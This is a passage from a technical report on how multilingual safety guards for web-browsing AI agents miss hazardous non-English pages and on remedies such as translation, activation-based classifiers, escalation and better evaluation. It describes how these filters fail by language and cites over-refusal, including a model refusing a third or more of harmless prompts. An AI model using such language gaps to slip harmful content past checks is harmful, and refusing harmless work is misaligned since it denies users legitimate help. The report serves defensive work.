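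Bansal and Mishra also used machine translation to produce all the non-English versions of these test sets. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, which contains naturally collected text, the larger model's F1 was only 56.8. CREST nominally supports 100 languages, but they published separate scores for only some of them. Mongolian, for example, belongs to one of the clusters but has no score.

Machine-translated training data can even make a guard worse. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that Singapore's government uses. F1 fell when the team added Malay and Tamil translations of local online comments to the training data, so they removed the translations. They suspect that the translation model lost the toxicity or misunderstood the context. NVIDIA had good results with translated data, but its examples were mostly requests to chatbots, which contain less slang. Technical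 pages are probably more like NVIDIA's examples.

### Translating the page first

With this remedy, software translates the page into English and passes the translation to a guard that works well in English. The underlying model still receives the original.

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, compared this approach with direct classification in 17 languages, using posts and comments that people had written and labelled. In 13 of 16 languages, the best combination of translator and English classifier had a higher AUC than the best off-the-shelf classifier applied to the original text. Where a classifier had been trained on the same kind of text in the same language, translation did better in only three of seven languages. Translation is therefore a good substitute when the available classifier does not suit the language, but a classifier trained on similar text in that language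 is usually better.

Translation helped less in languages with less web text and poorer translation, which are often the languages where direct classification is weakest. But when a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, did the classifying, it was more accurate on translated text than on the original in six of seven low-resource languages. This result may be more relevant because most current guards are language models.

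*Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification* (2023) found that translating the text first worked better for complex tasks such as commonsense reasoning, while multilingual models did better on simpler ones such as judging sentiment. Telling a dangerous protocol from an ordinary one is more like the complex tasks, which favours translation.

Translation errors cause the guard to miss a hazardous page when they remove the details that made it hazardous. For example, the translator might render a Mongolian page's local name for a pathogen as "the disease" and drop the units from a table. The guard then passes the page because the English text resembles general advice on animal care. The underlying model reads the original and may recover both details.

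The recall of the whole arrangement is:

recall = s × r + (1 − s) × g

In this formula, s is the share of hazardous pages whose hazard survives translation, r is the guard's recall on those pages, and g is the share of the other hazardous pages that it still flags. With hypothetical values of s = 0.8, r = 0.8 and g = 0.1, overall recall is 0.64 + 0.02, or 0.66. Translation doesn't have to be very good to improve on a guard that performs badly in the original language. If the same guard catches 40% of the untranslated pages, translation helps as long as s is above (0.4 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1), or about 0.43.

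*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) shows how much a weak translator can lower a guard's accuracy. Upadhayay and Behzadan trained a small translation model to cover 132 languages and used it to translate text for a 3-billion-parameter guard. The guard was 97.2% accurate on 500 chatbot responses in English. When the researchers translated those responses into the 132 languages with Google's software and back into English with their own model, average accuracy fell to 70.4%. The responses and the guard were the same, so the two translations account for the drop. The researchers traced the low scores in several languages to failures of their own translation model.

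The translation-based system was more accurate than Llama Guard 3, which classified the original text, in Hindi (85.0% against 72.8%), Thai, German and Portuguese. It was less accurate in French (70.4% against 87.2%), Spanish and Italian, which translation software usually handles well. An assessor therefore can't infer recall from a language's size and has to measure it for each pairing of translator and guard.

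The translator may also refuse to translate harmful text. In the Meta study, further training on translation reduced these refusals in every language. For a retrieval filter, a refusal could also be useful, since the developer can treat it as a reason to hold the page. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that errors are especially likely in dialects, mixed-language text and languages with complex word forms.

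It is sensible to use a translator at least as capable in the page's language as the underlying model, and it could be that model itself. The guard can also check both the original page and the translation, so that it still takes into account a Latin species name lost in translation. The main drawback is the extra computation, because a translator has to generate the whole page while a guard generates only a short verdict.

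### Classifying from the underlying model's activations

A separate guard may fail on a page that the underlying model understands. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, get around this by building the classifier on the underlying model's activations. They first looked for the layer where a sentence and its translation produce the most similar activations, using this score:

U-score = average similarity of translated pairs − average similarity of unrelated pairs

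If translated pairs have a similarity of 0.8 and unrelated pairs 0.3, the score is 0.5. Subtracting the similarity of unrelated pairs prevents a layer from scoring high just because all sentences look alike there. In Llama 3.3 70B, the score peaked at layer 57 of 81. Verma and colleagues averaged that layer's activations over all the tokens in a prompt and trained a small network to use the average to label the prompt as harmful or harmless. They trained it on 2,800 English examples and translations of them, and left Llama unchanged.

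The table shows accuracy by language group, averaged over the test sets.

| Classifier | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard | 88.3% | 85.6% | 2.7 points |
| PolyGuard | 94.5% | 79.2% | 15.3 points |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.2% | 75.8% | 6.4 points |
| WildGuard | 81.4% | 43.5% | 37.8 points |

OmniGuard has by far the smallest gap, although PolyGuard is more accurate in high-resource languages. OmniGuard also did well in languages it was not trained on, including Amharic and Zulu. This fits the interpretability research on features shared between languages. A classifier trained on the right layer may detect a harmful meaning that the model represents, even when the model does not refuse.

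One advantage of this design is that the filter and the underlying model tend to fail on the same pages. If the model can't understand a page in Wolof, the classifier will probably miss the hazard, but the agent can't do much with the page either. Verma and colleagues found that OmniGuard was generally more accurate in languages where Llama judged sentiment more accurately. In the exposure formula, a high miss rate would then be multiplied by a low use rate, which keeps the product small.

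There is much less evidence on false positives. Five of the seven English test sets that Verma and colleagues translated must contain almost only harmful prompts, because a classifier that flags almost nothing scored about 0% on them. The same classifier scored about 50% on the other two, where half the texts are harmless. On those two, PolyGuard was slightly more accurate than OmniGuard. PolyGuard was also two to three points more accurate on collections of Thai and Ukrainian toxic text, where OmniGuard's accuracy was only 68.7% and 73.1%.

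Verma and colleagues tested their method on prompts rather than web pages. Averaging activations over a long page could hide one hazardous paragraph among ordinary text, so a developer would probably need to average over short passages. The method also requires access to activations. The developer of a closed model has that access, but a company using the model through an API usually does not. That company could train a small classifier on vectors from a separate multilingual model, as Tan and colleagues did, but the filter and the agent would then use different representations of the page. The choice of separate model matters a great deal, since F1 in Tamil ranged from 3.8 to 66.6 across the six that Tan and colleagues tried.

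### Relying on the answer check

One could argue that the answer check makes the other remedies unnecessary for users who ask and receive answers in English. A page's contents reach these users only through the answer, which is in the language that guards handle best. The check also covers harmful content that the model remembers from training, which no page filter can stop. It needs no language detector or translator, and improving it helps with pages in every language. It should also catch much of what the filter missed only because of the page's language.

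This argument depends on the answer check's own miss rate, as the exposure formula shows. With no retrieval filter, Qwen3.6's exposure in Chinese is 0.279 (its finding rate) × 0.914 (its use rate), or 0.255. An answer check that misses 4.6% of harmful answers reduces this to about 0.01, and one that misses 30.1% reduces it to 0.08. Both miss rates are published figures for HaloGuard models in English. The retrained NVIDIA filter with no answer check would give 0.02. An answer check could therefore reduce exposure as much as a good multilingual filter, but only if its miss rate is low.

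The argument fails when the answer is not in English. A user may want a reply in the page's language, for example to pass it on to a colleague. Nawal and colleagues found that replying in that language also makes the underlying model less safe. When they required four commercial models to do so, the share of harmful answers rose from 50.3% to 57.4%, mainly because of Chinese and Hindi. A developer could have the agent write its answer in English, check that version, and then translate it, but this adds delay, and any translation errors reach the user.

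Some agents also act on what they read without including it in their answers. For example, an agent that can place orders, run code or fill in forms might use a quantity from a page and report only that the task is complete. The answer check would find nothing wrong, so stopping this requires a guard that examines each action before the agent takes it.

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* tested 19 guards of this kind on 1,220 recorded steps, translating the user's request but not the web pages or tool results. All the statistically significant drops in recall were in guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless steps instead, by up to 5 percentage points. The leading commercial models hardly changed. The study doesn't show how these guards would handle an English request and a Mongolian page.

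A hazardous procedure can also reach the user in parts, over several answers that each look harmless, whereas a retrieval filter could have assessed the whole page. The answer check may well be enough for an agent that only writes short English answers, but it should be a second layer for an agent that takes actions or answers in many languages.

### Holding back pages by language

The most cautious remedy is to detect each page's language and compare it with a list of languages in which the filter's recall is known. If the language is not on the list, the system withholds the page or sends it to a slower, better check. A developer could add this in a day without a new guard.

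Withholding every such page is wasteful. If an agent opens 1,000 technical pages in Mongolian and 10 are hazardous, blocking them all stops those 10 but also loses 990 harmless ones. A poor filter with a recall of 0.40 and a false positive rate of 0.02 would stop 4 of the hazardous pages and block about 20 harmless ones.

The losses would fall mostly on people who read those languages. A vet in Mongolia, for example, could no longer use the agent to search the country's veterinary bulletins. Sabadin and colleagues point out that people who use a model in their own language can already get less protection than English speakers. Blocking pages in those languages would reduce their access to information too. English speakers would also get worse answers on any subject where the best sources are local, such as the history of a livestock disease.

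Escalation avoids most of this cost. If pages in unlisted languages make up 0.5% of what the agent opens, sending them all to a check that costs 20 times as much as the usual filter adds 0.005 × 20, or 10%, to the cost of filtering. The second check could be a much larger guard, a translation step or both. The pattern by size in the agent-guard study gives some reason to expect a larger guard to perform more consistently across languages, although nobody seems to have tested this on pages. Human reviewers are too slow for a user who is waiting for an answer, but they could label a sample of the escalated pages to supply the missing measurement.

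The language detector can also put pages in the wrong group, such as pages in several languages or pages in Hindi written in Latin letters. When the detector is unsure, escalating the page is safer than assuming it is in English.

### Matching the remedy to the exposure estimate

The right choice depends on which rates in the exposure estimate are high and which are unknown.

| Result of the estimate | Remedy to try first | Reason |
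|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely finds technical pages in the language | Escalate the few it finds | Retraining would cost much more than the small exposure justifies |
| Many pages, many filter misses, good translation | Translate now and retrain the guard later | Translation works at once, and a well-trained guard is usually better and cheaper to run |
| Many pages, many filter misses, and a high AUC | Change the threshold for that language | The guard already separates harmful from harmless pages |
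| The agent understands the language far better than any available guard | Classify from activations, if the developer controls the model | The filter then benefits from the agent's own understanding |
| Filter misses are about equally common in English | Train the guard on technical pages | The problem is the type of text, not the language |
| Filter misses are unknown | Escalate until someone has measured them | Escalation costs users far less than blocking |
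| The answer check misses a lot, or answers are often not in English | Improve the answer check, or check an English version first | A better page filter would not stop harmful content from the model's memory |

For the Chinese, German and French pages in the earlier comparison, translation followed by retraining is the natural choice, because those languages have large technical literatures and good translators, and the agent finds pages in them fairly often. For Yoruba or Zulu, where technical pages are scarce, escalation is probably enough for now. The developer needs to revisit the choice whenever it upgrades the agent, since a stronger agent finds more of these pages.

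### Checking the result

An evaluation should report a filter's recall and false positive rate for each language, at the threshold the deployed system uses. HaloGuard 1.0's average F1 across languages is 86.1, only a point below its English score, but it scores about 66 in the two weakest groups. The evaluation should therefore name the language where the filter does worst. It should also state how many pages the test included, because a filter that catches 95 of 100 hazardous pages could still have a true miss rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

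Harmless test pages should resemble the hazardous ones, so that the test can show whether a filter blocks too much. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of models' refusals, pairs each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one for the same reason. It found that GPT-OSS-20B refused between 32% and 45% of the harmless prompts, so part of its apparent safety came from refusing too much. For a retrieval filter, a pair could be a hazardous page about a pathogen and an ordinary veterinary bulletin about the same pathogen.

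The test set also needs text written by native speakers. *How I Aligned Your Model* compared translated prompts with versions adapted to local culture, and the adapted versions exposed failures that the translations missed. *SingGuard* reports that the F1 score of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, in loose mode, fell from 84.1 on the translated prompts in PolyGuardPrompts to 52.0 on RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts in many languages. Some of this drop comes from the change of task. The developers of HaloGuard 1.0 left RTP-LX out of their evaluation because an insult is not a request for dangerous help. For hazardous pages, the native text has to be technical, so Tan and colleagues' method of having native speakers write test cases would require speakers with the relevant expertise.

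Good results in English can't replace any of this. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, reports that every family of guards it tested scored highest in English, where one 8-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 98.6.

Assessors should also be careful with scores recalculated after a guard's developers correct the benchmark's labels. HaloGuard 1.0's developers reviewed 1,420 of its errors on English benchmarks and decided that the benchmark was wrong in 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the false alarms. Their corrections cut the smaller model's measured miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. Benchmarks contain bad labels, but the developers judged the labels by their own rules. They reviewed only the guard's errors, so they could not find cases where the guard's verdict matched a wrong label. Independent reviewers should check a random sample of all the test pages without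 seeing the guard's verdicts.

To show that a remedy caused an improvement, the assessor should run the old and new filters on the same pages, including English ones, where recall may have fallen. Some guards also give different verdicts when nothing important has changed. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* measured this by repeating runs and by altering only the spaces in a request, then subtracted those changes from the effect of translation. The assessor could make the same correction when testing pages.

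The final test should use the product as people in each country receive it. When Nawal and colleagues translated the system instructions and tool descriptions into the language of the request, four commercial models opened pages for harmful requests 5.8 to 12.1 percentage points more often. A developer who tested only the English configuration would have missed that increase.
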